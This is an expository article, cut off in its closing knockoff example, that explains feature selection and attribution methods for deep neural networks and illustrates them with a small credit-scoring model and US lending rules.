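# Feature selection and feature attribution in deep learning, with their use in financial decisions

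## Three questions about a model's inputs

Feature selection and feature attribution are two families of methods for working out what the inputs of a predictive model contribute. A feature, or input, is a measured variable that the model receives, such as an applicant's income. Feature selection chooses a subset of the inputs on which to train or run a model. Feature attribution scores each input's contribution to a single prediction. Both are fairly easy for a short linear formula, where each input has one coefficient, but much harder for a deep neural network, which mixes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic.

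### Tables, networks and two kinds of error

Much of the data in business and medicine comes as tables. Each row is a case, such as a borrower. One column holds the outcome, such as whether the borrower defaulted, and the other columns hold the inputs. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the typical format in credit risk work.

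A neural network is a function that turns the input values of a row into a prediction. It computes weighted sums of the inputs, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this on the results. Training adjusts the weights to bring the predictions closer to the known outcomes. The training error is the average error on the rows used for training, and the test error is the average error on rows held back from it. The test error is the better guide to how accurate the model will be on new cases.

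A model's error on its training data can differ a lot from its error on new data, because a flexible model can fit coincidences, and each extra input makes a coincidence more likely. A column of ten coin flips has a 1 in 1,024 chance of exactly matching the outcomes of ten borrowers. With 3,000 such columns, there is about a 95% chance that at least one matches. A model built on that column would have no training error but would be useless for predicting the eleventh borrower's outcome. Real datasets can have similar proportions. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes gene studies with fewer than 100 patients and 6,000 to 60,000 variables.

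For years, gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, usually outperformed neural networks on tables, but that has changed. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables. It predicts on a new table from examples supplied as context, without changing its weights. Baesens and colleagues compared 33 classification methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults, and two such networks, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the strongest average results. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) presents a successor that handles up to a million rows and 6,000 inputs. Tuned ensembles of conventional networks still beat it on very large tables and on tests that predict later cases from earlier ones, as lenders usually must, though it matches the best of them on these time-ordered tests for tables of up to 100,000 rows. Whichever performs better, the model whose inputs need explaining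 is now quite likely to be a deep network.

### A credit model small enough to check by hand

Consider a model with three inputs, each 0 or 1. L is 1 if the applicant has a recent late payment. U is 1 if card utilisation is high, meaning that the applicant is using a large share of the available card limits. H is 1 if the credit history is short. The risk score is

f = 0.10 + 0.20L + 0.10U + 0.30LU

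H does not appear in the formula, so only four scores are possible:

| | U = 0 | U = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| L = 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

An applicant with L = U = H = 1 scores 0.70.

This model is a tiny neural network. When L and U are each 0 or 1, the product LU equals max(0, L + U − 1), and taking the maximum of zero and a weighted sum is a standard nonlinear step in modern networks. A real network has far too many such steps for anyone to read the answer off the formula. This model's formula is simple enough to show the answer directly, so the model is useful for checking a method's results.

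### Keeping, relying on and explaining

The selection question is which inputs the lender should keep. It concerns the data and all the models that the lender could train on it. Suppose that L and U always agree in the lender's records, so that every borrower with a late payment also has high utilisation and nobody else does. Then the simpler formula 0.10 + 0.60L gives every borrower on record the same score as f. The lender can stop collecting U without changing any scores, as long as the pattern holds.

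A different question is which inputs matter to the trained model overall. A measure of this is called global importance. U matters to f whatever the records look like, because switching U from 0 to 1 raises f's score by 0.10 or 0.40. How much an input matters overall also depends on the population. If only 2 applicants in 100 have a recent late payment, L raises the score for only those two, so its average effect across all applicants will look small.

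For one of those two applicants, though, L may account for most of the score, and attribution measures this. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses a loan model to distinguish attribution, which describes how influential an input was in the decision on a specific applicant, from importance across all the training data. Attribution needs a baseline, a reference input to compare with. If the baseline is L = U = H = 0, which scores 0.10, the applicant who scores 0.70 is 0.60 above it. L alone adds 0.20 and U alone adds 0.10. The other 0.30 appears only when both are present, so an attribution method needs a rule for dividing it. A popular choice is Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over the orders in which inputs can be added.

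These questions are easy to confuse in practice. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a data scientist who trains one model on 731 days of bike rentals and ranks its inputs in two ways. One method shuffles a column and measures how much the error rises. The other retrains the model without the column. Both top-six lists include temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011, but in different orders because the methods measure different things.

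### Mattering to the data and mattering to the model

H most clearly shows the difference between what is informative in the data and what the model uses. Suppose that H equals U for every borrower on record, and that high utilisation is associated with default. Then H is informative about default, but f does not use it. The lender could equally have ended up with a second model, 0.10 + 0.20L + 0.10H + 0.30LH. The two models make the same predictions and the same errors on the recorded borrowers, so testing on those records cannot distinguish them. But for a new applicant with a late payment, a short history and low utilisation, the original model gives 0.30 and the second gives 0.70.

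In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model of five-year mortality on US health survey data. They used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference as inputs and deliberately left out body mass index. One way of computing Shapley values gave body mass index no credit, while another gave it some because it correlates with inputs the model uses. Chen and colleagues argue that both can be right, depending on whether the aim is to describe the model or the data.

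A well-trained model can also leave out an input that is related to the outcome. Ewald and colleagues construct a case where one input affects how widely the outcome varies but not its average. A model that minimises squared error predicts the average, so the best such model does not use the input.

Conversely, a model can rely on an input that has nothing to do with the outcome. Ewald and colleagues take an outcome unrelated to an input X1, add an exact copy X2, and use the model X1 − X2. On real rows the two inputs cancel, and the expected squared error is 1. Shuffling X1 so that it no longer matches X2 raises the error to 3, which shows that the model depends on X1. The model is artificial, but a network that has learned to use a column of coin flips similarly depends on an uninformative input.

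Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, bring some order to this by asking what it would mean for an input to be irrelevant. They define several answers. Here they are for H and U, still supposing that the two always agree in the data:

| Sense of "irrelevant" | Condition | H | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Alone, it carries no information about the outcome | Relevant | Relevant |
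| Conditional | It adds no information once all other inputs are known | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Predictive | The best available model does equally well without it | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Functional | Changing it never changes the model's output | Irrelevant | Relevant |
| Causal | Intervening on it would not change the outcome | Unknown | Unknown |

Feature selection mostly concerns the conditional and predictive rows, and explaining a trained model concerns the functional row. The causal row is separate from both. Neither the formula nor the records are enough to determine whether paying down a card would make a borrower less likely to default.

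Raskutti and colleagues also prove that some of these senses coincide under certain conditions. For instance, the functional and conditional senses agree if the inputs fully determine the outcome, no input is redundant, and the function is reasonably smooth. Credit data will rarely meet these conditions, because default depends partly on luck and credit inputs overlap heavily.

For a lender, the difference matters legally. A refused applicant in the United States may be entitled to the principal reasons for the refusal. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons for a refusal based on a credit scoring system must relate only to factors that the system actually scored. Since f does not score the length of a credit history, the lender cannot give "short credit history" as a reason for a refusal based on f, however often applicants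 with short histories default. The bank also has to understand the model for its own purposes. The Federal Reserve's nonbinding *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) ties effective use of a model to a clear understanding of its limitations.

### Redundancy, interaction and XOR

Selection would be simple if each input could be scored alone and the best ones kept. Two things get in the way.

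A redundant feature is an input whose information other inputs already carry. If X1 determines the outcome and X2 is X1 plus a little noise, X2 predicts very well alone but adds nothing once X1 is known. A ranking that scores each input separately would put both near the top. This is why Guyon and Elisseeff separate relevance from usefulness. Choosing the most relevant inputs usually does not produce the best subset, and a good subset may leave out many relevant inputs.

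Two correlated variables can look like duplicates and still separate classes better together than either does alone. Guyon and Elisseeff describe two classes whose centres lie at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), with independent noise of standard deviation 1 on each variable. Averaging the two variables keeps the distance between the class centres at 2 and reduces the noise by a factor of √2. If the two noises tend to have opposite signs, averaging cancels even more of the noise. The second variable adds no information only when the two are perfectly correlated.

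The other obstacle is interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. In the credit model, a late payment adds 0.20 to the score when utilisation is low and 0.50 when it is high. L and U each have some effect alone, so scoring inputs one at a time would probably still detect them, but it would detect neither input of an XOR ("exclusive or") function.

Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and let the outcome Y be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The four combinations are equally likely:

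| X1 | X2 | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Y is 1 in half the rows with X1 = 0 and in half the rows with X1 = 1, so X1 alone carries no information about Y. By symmetry, neither does X2. But together they determine Y. A procedure that scores each input separately and discards those with a score of zero removes both, and a network trained afterwards cannot recover them.

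With XOR, neither input shows a signal on its own only if both are perfectly balanced, which is rare in real data. If X1 were 1 in 60% of rows, Y would be 1 in 60% of the rows with X2 = 0 and in 40% of those with X2 = 1, so X2 would show a signal. A milder problem is much more common in practice. Scores for single inputs understate those that work mainly through interactions, and with few rows the remaining signal can be lost in the noise.

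### Filters, wrappers and embedded methods

The obvious remedy is to score whole subsets. In *SelectArena*, Schäfer, Matus and colleagues (2026) define the problem as choosing the subset S that maximises u(S), the usefulness of S to a given model, while keeping the total cost of its inputs within a budget b. If every input costs the same, the budget is just a limit on how many to keep. Each input is either in or out, so d inputs have 2^d subsets, which soon becomes too many to score. The credit model's three inputs have 8 subsets, 20 inputs have about a million, and 6,000 inputs have a number of subsets that is 1,807 digits long. Practical methods therefore search only a small part of the space or avoid the search.

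Feature selection may do less to improve accuracy with the newest networks. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried 26 ways of reworking the inputs, four of them selection methods, on successive tabular foundation models. When they chose the best method for each classification dataset with hindsight, the median gain in macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally, fell from 1.21 points for the first TabPFN to 0.25 points for the third version. Their tables had only 4 to 41 inputs, though, so there was little to remove, and the result may not hold for tables with thousands. Selection can also make prediction cheaper and faster and give a better understanding of the process behind the data, according to Guyon and Elisseeff. Schäfer and colleagues mention clinicians who must choose among diagnostic tests because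 of time and money, and a better network does not remove those limits.

Selection methods fall into three kinds, according to the part that the predictive model plays.

A filter chooses inputs before training and independently of the model. The simplest filters score each input by its correlation or mutual information with the outcome, which takes only d scores, one per input. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it also detects nonlinear relationships. These simple filters fail on XOR because they score each input separately, but other filters score inputs jointly.

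A wrapper treats the model as a black box. It trains the model on a candidate subset of inputs, measures the error on held-out rows, and repeats with another subset. Forward selection starts with no inputs and adds the most helpful one at each step. Backward elimination starts with all of them and removes the least helpful. The direction matters on XOR because adding either input first gives no gain, while dropping either input from the full set cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%. Wrappers can account for interactions that scoring each input alone would miss, but they require training the model repeatedly. Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023) excluded wrappers from their comparison in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* because they found that wrappers generally require too much computation for deep networks.

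An embedded method selects inputs during training. Each split in a decision tree uses one column, and columns that no split uses drop out of the model. The Lasso adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients in a linear regression, which pushes some of them to exactly zero. With an embedded method, one training run produces both a model and a choice of inputs, which is a large part of the appeal for networks that are slow to train.

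## Selecting inputs while the network trains

The Lasso cannot remove an input from a network by setting a single coefficient to zero, because each input feeds every unit in the first hidden layer. If that layer has 100 units, each input has 100 weights, and the network is certain to ignore the input only when all 100 are zero. Most embedded methods for deep networks deal with this problem.

### Penalties on the first layer

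A lasso penalty on each separate weight tends to leave a few of the 100 nonzero, and one is enough to keep the input in use. The group lasso penalises them together. Let Wⱼ be the list of first-layer weights attached to input j, and ‖Wⱼ‖ its length, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For a regression on n rows, training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ Σⱼ ‖Wⱼ‖

The first part is the mean squared error. The second is a penalty on each input, proportional to the length of its weight vector, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

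This penalty can produce exact zeros because its pull stays equally strong however short Wⱼ gets. A squared penalty's pull fades as the weights shrink, so it never removes them completely. The usual training procedure, proximal gradient descent, alternates between an ordinary gradient step that reduces the error and a second step that shortens every Wⱼ by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it is already shorter than that. For example, if the amount is 0.1 and there are two hidden units, an input's weights of (0.6, 0.8) have length 1, which shrinks to 0.9, giving (0.54, 0.72). Weights of (0.03, 0.04) have length 0.05, so both become zero and the input is off. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) points out that with ordinary gradient descent alone, the weights do not reach zero and somebody has to choose a cutoff afterwards.

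The selected inputs are those with nonzero weights, and the lengths ‖Wⱼ‖ rank them. The ranking means little unless the inputs are on a common scale, since measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars makes the weight needed for the same effect 1,000 times larger.

A more serious problem is that every input pays the same price. A λ high enough to remove the irrelevant inputs also shrinks the relevant ones, which hurts predictions, so tuning λ for accuracy tends to settle on a value that lets irrelevant inputs through. The adaptive group lasso trains twice to get around this. The first run is a plain group lasso, which gives rough weights Ŵⱼ. The second run replaces the penalty with

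ζ Σⱼ ‖Wⱼ‖ / ‖Ŵⱼ‖^γ

where ζ is a new overall price and γ is a positive constant. With γ = 2, an input whose first-run weights had length 2 pays a quarter of the standard price, while one with length 0.1 pays 100 times the standard price. An input that the first run removed entirely cannot come back.

A selection method is consistent if the probability that it keeps exactly the right inputs approaches 1 as the number of rows grows. *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (Dinh and Ho, 2020) proved that this method is consistent for networks with one hidden layer. *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* (Dinh and Ho, 2020) extended the result to deep networks.

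The proof is difficult because a network has no unique correct set of weights. Shuffling the hidden units, for example, changes the weights but not the function. The proof therefore relies on two facts that hold for every weight setting that reproduces the true function. The weights of each relevant input stay a minimum distance from zero, and setting the weights of the irrelevant inputs to zero lowers the penalty without changing the function. So in the first run the irrelevant weights shrink towards zero and the relevant ones do not. The penalty on an irrelevant input in the second run therefore grows without limit, until it exceeds any reduction in error that the input could bring by fitting noise.

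The theorem assumes that the outcome is the output of a network of the fitted form plus noise, that the network's size stays fixed as the number of rows grows, and that its nonlinear steps are analytic (very smooth) functions such as the hyperbolic tangent. It also assumes that the inputs vary continuously with no perfect correlations. The three-input credit model does not meet several of these assumptions. Its inputs are 0 or 1, its network form uses max(0, L + U − 1), which has a corner, and H may duplicate U.

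Even when the assumptions hold, a realistic amount of data may not be enough to identify the right inputs. Dinh and Ho generated 100 datasets of 5,000 rows from random networks that used 10 of 50 inputs. The adaptive version selected exactly the right 10 in 63 datasets, while plain group lasso never did. In one run, both methods fitted a constant. In the rest, plain group lasso always kept some irrelevant inputs, while the adaptive version's mistakes were to drop relevant ones. Dinh and Ho say this only hints at a flaw in plain group lasso, since nobody has proved that it is inconsistent for networks.

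If H equals U for every borrower, the first hidden layer depends only on the sum of their weight vectors. Dividing a given sum w between them in any proportion gives the same penalty, because ‖0.3w‖ + ‖0.7w‖ = ‖w‖, so plain group lasso doesn't favor dropping either input. In the adaptive version, the penalty is smallest when all the weight is on whichever input had the longer weight vector in the first run. The adaptive version will therefore probably drop one input, but the random starting weights may determine which. In the example from the previous section, that choice decided whether a new applicant scored 0.30 or 0.70.

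### LassoNet's direct connection

Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, get back to one coefficient per input by adding a direct linear path from the inputs to the output:

f(x) = Σⱼ θⱼxⱼ + g(x)

Here g is an ordinary network with first-layer weights Wⱼ. Training minimises

Loss + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|, subject to |Wⱼₖ| ≤ M|θⱼ| for every hidden unit k

An input's direct weight, θⱼ, limits the size of its hidden-layer weights in proportion. If θⱼ is zero, those weights must be zero too, so the input has no effect on the output. M controls how much nonlinearity each unit of direct weight allows. At M = 0, only the linear path remains and the method is the ordinary Lasso. As M grows without limit, the method becomes an unrestricted network. Lemhadri and colleagues use M = 10 by default.

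This looks like bad news for an input that matters only through interactions, since it has no use for a direct weight. The training step is cleverer than that. After each gradient step, an operation called Hier-Prox finds, for each input, the permitted pair of direct and hidden weights with the best trade-off between staying close to the current values and keeping the penalty low. Take one hidden unit, M = 1, a direct weight of 0.2, a hidden weight of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.3. An ordinary lasso step would look at the direct weight alone and set it to zero, because 0.2 is less than 0.3. Hier-Prox chooses a common value b for both weights by minimising

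½(0.2 − b)² + ½(0.6 − b)² + 0.3b

The minimum is at b = 0.25. The direct weight increases because the hidden weight cannot grow without it. The network can therefore keep an XOR input, but the input also gains a linear effect that the rest of the network has to cancel. A larger M reduces this linear effect.

LassoNet starts by training the full network on all inputs. It then raises λ by a small percentage, trains for some more epochs (passes through the data), and repeats until no inputs are left. Each stage starts from the weights of the previous one. This gives a sequence of models, from all inputs to none, and a held-out error for each. Inputs can be ranked by the value of λ at which they drop out. Lemhadri and colleagues found that starting with few inputs and adding more, as is standard for the linear Lasso, left the network stuck in solutions that did worse on new data.

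The penalty makes the surviving weights too small, so Lemhadri and colleagues recommend retraining on the selected inputs alone if prediction is the goal. They also note that the method does not measure statistical significance. A lender might get a list of 12 inputs, for example, with no indication of how likely each is to be there by chance.

Another weakness of both first-layer methods is that they depend on how the weights are scaled across layers. In a network whose nonlinear step is max(0, ·), dividing all first-layer weights and biases by 10 and multiplying the second-layer weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. But it cuts the group lasso penalty to a tenth and makes LassoNet's limit on the hidden weights ten times looser. Bounds or penalties on the later layers restrict this rescaling, but the size of a first-layer weight is still only a rough guide to how much the input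 affects the output.

### Penalties on gradients

Deep Lasso, which Cherepanova and colleagues proposed alongside their benchmark, penalises an input's effect instead of its weights. Let Xⱼ be the column of training values for input j. The gradient ∂Loss/∂Xⱼ is a list of n numbers, one per row, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that row's value of the input changes. Training minimises

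α Loss + (1 − α) Σⱼ ‖∂Loss/∂Xⱼ‖

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The penalty groups the rows in the way that group lasso groups weights, so it pushes an input towards having no effect on any row. Rescaling weights between layers doesn't help the network avoid it, since the gradient depends only on the function that the network computes.

For a linear model the idea reduces to the ordinary Lasso, though with a catch. Take f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ + b and penalise the gradient of the output instead of the loss. The gradient with respect to input j is wⱼ on every row. The length of a list of n copies of wⱼ is √n |wⱼ|, so the penalty is

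√n Σⱼ |wⱼ|

This is the Lasso penalty multiplied by a constant, and it is the case for which Cherepanova and colleagues prove the equivalence.

But their actual training objective uses the gradient of the loss. With mean squared error, the gradient on row i is (2/n)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)wⱼ, and the penalty works out as

(2/√n) × RMSE × Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where RMSE is the root mean squared error on the training rows. This ranks the inputs in the same order as the Lasso weights, but the strength of the penalty now depends on how well the model fits. A model that fits its training data perfectly pays nothing, however many inputs it uses. Something similar should hold for classification, where rows that the model already predicts confidently and correctly contribute almost nothing to the gradient. So the method needs some protection against overfitting, such as early stopping.

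After training, ‖∂Loss/∂Xⱼ‖ is input j's importance score. Deep Lasso doesn't remove inputs itself, so Cherepanova and colleagues keep the k highest-scoring inputs and train a new network on them. Deep Lasso works with any differentiable model, including transformers, and it did best in their hardest tests, where the added inputs were products of the original ones.

Gradients are less suitable for yes-or-no inputs, because they measure the effect of tiny changes that no applicant can make. In the credit model, switching L from 0 to 1 when U = 1 raises the score by 0.50. When the model is written with the product LU, its gradient for L at L = 0 and U = 1 is also 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50. When it is written as a network with max(0, L + U − 1), the maximum has a corner at that point. Common software takes the gradient of the maximum to be 0 there, so the gradient for L is 0.20. The gradients differ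 even though the two forms give every possible applicant the same score. The benchmark would not have exposed this problem, because all of its datasets had only numerical inputs.

### Random gates

A more direct approach is to put a switch on each input and charge for every switch that is on. The trouble is that gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, and a switch is either on or off. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* makes the switches random and trains the probabilities. Each input xⱼ is multiplied by a gate

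zⱼ = max(0, min(1, μⱼ + εⱼ))

where training adjusts μⱼ, and εⱼ is fresh random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The objective is the average loss over the random gates plus

λ Σⱼ Φ(μⱼ/σ)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ(μⱼ/σ) is the probability that gate j is above zero, meaning at least partly open. The sum is the expected number of open gates.

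All gates start at μ = 0.5, and σ is 0.5 throughout. A gate is open if the noise is above −0.5, which is one standard deviation below its mean, and the probability of that is Φ(1) = 0.84. In more detail, the gate is fully shut (z = 0) 16% of the time, fully open (z = 1) another 16%, and in between for the other 68%. The penalty pushes μ downwards with a force equal to the slope of Φ(μ/σ) times λ. If the input reduces the loss by enough, the loss pushes μ up harder than this, and otherwise the gate drifts shut:

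| μ | Chance that the gate is open | Downward push, divided by λ | Gate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0 |

The choice of σ = 0.5 comes from the same calculation. At the starting point μ = 0.5, it gives the largest possible initial push, which helps move irrelevant inputs toward removal before the network learns to use them.

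After training, the noise is removed and each gate takes the fixed value max(0, min(1, μ)), as in the last column. In the paper's synthetic tests, these values all ended up at 0 or 1. This makes sense because a partly open gate multiplies a useful input by a random number, so predictions improve if μ rises far enough that the noise no longer matters. When the signal is weak, though, the network can overfit before the gates settle. In that case, the paper recommends stopping early and keeping the inputs whose gates exceed a cutoff such as 0.5.

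The noise also lets the method correct its mistakes. If a gate reaches zero without noise, it blocks its input and the gradient through it vanishes, so the input never returns. Noise occasionally opens a mostly shut gate, which allows training to recover an input that helps. In one of the paper's linear regression runs, the gate of a relevant input recovered in this way after about 4,000 epochs. The high starting probability also helps the method find interactions. For XOR, opening gate 1 helps only when gate 2 is open, and at the start both are open in 0.84² = 71% of draws. For an interaction among five inputs, all five gates are open in 42% of draws, so the early signal is weaker.

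Gates treat duplicates differently from the group lasso because the penalty for two open gates is twice the penalty for one. If U and H always agree, keeping both adds to the penalty without adding information. Early in training, a copy is still somewhat useful because the other gate may be shut. At μ = 0.5, one gate is shut 16% of the time, but both are shut only 2.5% of the time. Which copy survives is still arbitrary. The paper proves that searching over gate probabilities has the same solution as searching over subsets. The proof assumes that each relevant input adds information when all the others are known, which isn't true of exact copies.

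Older methods used a different kind of random gate. The Concrete distribution starts from a logistic random variable and squeezes it through an S-shaped function, which gives a value strictly between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(log a + ℓ)/β))

Here ℓ is the logistic noise, a is the trained parameter, and β, between 0 and 1, controls how closely the values of s bunch near 0 and 1. Since s never equals 0, these gates can rank the inputs but cannot remove any. The Hard-Concrete distribution fixes this by stretching the range of s slightly beyond 0 and 1, then clipping the result back to between 0 and 1. If the stretched range is −0.1 to 1.1, any s below 0.083 becomes exactly 0 and any above 0.917 becomes exactly 1.

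Logistic noise produces extreme values more often than normal noise does, which makes the gradient estimates less reliable. The Hard-Concrete distribution was designed for compressing networks, where this is a minor problem because it hardly matters which of many interchangeable weights are removed, but it matters a lot for feature selection. In the paper's digit-recognition experiment, repeated from 20 random starts, both kinds of gate gave similar accuracy, but the Hard-Concrete gates selected quite different pixels from run to run. A lender that has to justify its choice of inputs would want the more stable method.

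Dropout feature ranking, which Chang, Rampasek and Goldenberg proposed in 2017, applies Concrete gates to a network that is already trained. It learns a separate dropout rate for each input, which is the probability that the input is randomly set to zero. A penalty on keeping inputs pushes these rates up, and the inputs with the lowest rates rank highest. The method only ranks inputs, so selecting them requires a cutoff and another round of training. It may have new uses with tabular foundation models. Their weights stay fixed, so a first-layer penalty cannot change them, but in principle one could still train gates in front of the frozen network.

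### A second network that searches

Wojtas and Chen (2020), in *Feature Importance Ranking for Deep Learning*, go back to searching over subsets, as a wrapper does, but avoid training a new model for each one. The user fixes the number of inputs to keep, s. A mask m is a list of zeros and ones with exactly s ones, marking the inputs in use. One network, the operator, makes predictions from the masked inputs. Another, the selector, takes only a mask and predicts the operator's average loss with it. The selector minimises

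½ × average over masks of (predicted loss − actual loss)²

Training goes as follows:

1. The operator trains on random masks for several thousand batches, until its loss differs reliably from one mask to another.
2. The selector trains on the masks tried so far in the current round and the losses that the operator had on them.
3. The selector proposes a mask. Starting from a value of ½ for every input, the algorithm computes the gradient of the selector's output with respect to each entry and keeps the s best inputs. It then tries swapping the weakest input in the subset for the strongest one outside it, for up to five rounds.
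4. The operator trains on this mask, some randomly altered versions of it, the best mask from the previous round and some new random ones. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

The random masks are meant to keep the search from settling too early. They are needed because each round tries only a few dozen masks, while one experiment, which selects 85 of 784 pixels, has more than 10^115 possible masks. Wojtas and Chen report that the procedure generally converges to a local optimum, meaning a subset that small changes don't improve, though a better subset may exist.

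At the end, the method ranks the inputs by the selector's gradients at the final mask. The paper is confusing about the signs of these gradients. The selector predicts a loss, so if including an input helps, the prediction should fall and the gradient should be negative. Yet the paper describes keeping the inputs with the largest gradients and treating those with negative gradients as unimportant. That is correct only if the selector's output represents performance, such as the negative of the loss, and anyone reimplementing the method has to settle this first.

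Masking an input replaces it with zero, but zero may be a real value. In credit data, for example, L = 0 means that an applicant has no recent late payment, which is different from the payment history being unknown. Wojtas and Chen therefore feed the mask to the operator along with the masked inputs, so that masked inputs differ from real zeros. Stochastic gates do not pass on the mask, so during training a shut gate on a 0/1 input looks the same as a real zero.

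The method's main shortcut, using a single operator for all the subsets, may introduce error. The operator's loss on a subset may be higher than that of a model trained on that subset alone, especially if the operator has rarely been trained on it. The user must also choose s in advance or run the method for several values, and training two networks in alternation takes a lot of computation.

Every method in this section can favor an input that reveals the answer, as one of Wojtas and Chen's datasets shows. The task was to identify types of glass, and, following an earlier study, they included each row's ID number as an input. The file lists the rows by type, so the ID nearly reveals the type, and it became one of the most important inputs. Accuracy was above 90% with it and 75–80% without it. A loan table can have the same fault, for instance if it has a column that staff fill in only after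 a borrower defaults. Selection methods will rank such a column highly because it predicts default well.

### Attention weights as importance scores

Transformers seem to offer a ranking of their inputs without adding anything to training. The FT-Transformer, a transformer for tables, turns each input into a list of numbers called a token and adds one extra token that collects information for the prediction. Each layer updates every token with a weighted average of all the tokens' contents. These attention weights are positive, add up to 1 and depend on the row. Cherepanova and colleagues score an input by the average attention weight on it when the extra token is updated, taken over all layers, validation rows and attention heads (parallel sets of weights within a layer). The method does not switch off any inputs.

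With noise columns added, the FT-Transformer performed about as well as boosted trees and better than a plain network. Attention might be filtering out the noise, which is why attention weights were tried as a measure of each input's importance. But there are good reasons to doubt that the weights measure importance.

The attention weight measures how much of a token goes into the average, not what the token contributes. If one token has weight 0.9 and content 0.01, and another has weight 0.1 and content 1, they contribute 0.009 and 0.1, so the second has about 11 times the effect with a ninth of the attention. After the first layer, the tokens are also already mixtures. The token that started as L may by then carry information about U, but all of its weight in the average still counts toward L. The weights must also add up to 1, so some inputs receive weight even when none is informative.

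Some methods designed for choosing inputs use attention. Sun, Meng and Wen (2026) say in *MAFS* that those with a single attention head are sensitive to their starting values and can rank inputs differently in repeated runs on the same data. Their own three-stage method tries to fix this by starting from filter scores.

First, several filters, such as correlation and rank correlation, score every input separately. MAFS standardises each filter's scores and passes them to a head of its own. Each head is a small network that turns the list of scores into a list of weights αⱼ, multiplies the inputs by these weights, and learns to predict the outcome from the result. Its objective is

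Loss + λ Σⱼ τⱼ|αⱼ|, where τⱼ = min(1/(|wⱼ| + c)^γ, τ_max)

Here wⱼ is the standardised filter score, c is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and τ_max caps the penalty. This follows the adaptive lasso, but uses filter scores instead of a first training run. Finally, MAFS pools the top K inputs from every head, trains a tree-based model on the pool, and ranks the inputs by how much they improve the trees' splits.

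The "attention" in MAFS is rather different from a transformer's. The weights αⱼ are the same for every row and need not be positive or add up to 1, which makes them closer to trainable gates. They are used only to choose which inputs reach the last stage, and the final ranking comes from the trees.

The penalty can also favour inputs with very low filter scores over average ones. Standardising subtracts the mean, so an input with an average score has wⱼ near 0 and receives the largest penalty, while one that scores far below average has a large |wⱼ| and receives a small one. This may do limited harm when most of the 100,000 inputs score close to zero and a few score much higher, because then hardly any are far below average. With fewer inputs and more evenly spread scores, the penalty could protect the wrong inputs.

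MAFS starts with filters that score inputs one at a time, so inputs that work only through interactions begin at a disadvantage. Training can still raise their weights, because each head receives all the inputs together. In simulations by Sun and colleagues with 100,000 continuous inputs and a continuous outcome, MAFS recovered 86% of the relevant inputs when their effects were linear and 56% when they were interactions. It did better than the alternatives in both cases, and the gap between 86% and 56% is about what one would expect given the initial filters.

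## How well selection methods find the right inputs

None of the methods described so far estimates how many inputs were selected by chance. Even the consistency proof for the adaptive group lasso gives no error rate for a dataset the size of a lender's.

### Comparing each input with a fake

Knockoffs give an error rate. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of an input that mimics how the input relates to all the others. Formally, swapping any of the inputs with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of inputs and knockoffs unchanged. The procedure that generates the copy never uses the outcome, so the copy adds no information about the outcome beyond what the real inputs contain.

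The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) credits the knockoff method to Barber and Candès. Their original version controls the share of false selections in a linear model with at least as many rows of data as inputs. *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced "model-X" knockoffs, which need no assumption about how the outcome depends on the inputs but require the user to know the joint distribution of the inputs.

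This suits neural networks, since nobody knows in advance what function a network will learn. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *DeepPINK*, designed a network that takes each input together with its knockoff. The pair enters a shared unit, the input with weight zⱼ and the knockoff with weight z̃ⱼ, and an ordinary network sits on top of these units. From there on, both have the same route to the output. If cⱼ is the combined weight along that route, which comes from multiplying the later layers' weight matrices, the input's score is

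Wⱼ = (zⱼcⱼ)² − (z̃ⱼcⱼ)²

A positive score means the network relied more on the real input than on the fake one. If the real input adds no information once the others are known, it is interchangeable with the fake, and its score Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative scores therefore roughly estimates how many large positive scores are due to chance.

The user picks a limit q on the expected share of false selections. The rule finds the smallest t for which

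(1 + number of inputs with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of inputs with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

and keeps the inputs with Wⱼ ≥ t. Suppose that there are 100 inputs, q is 0.20, and the scores give these counts:

| t | Inputs with W ≥ t | Inputs with W ≤ −t | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 0 | 1/12 = 0.08 |
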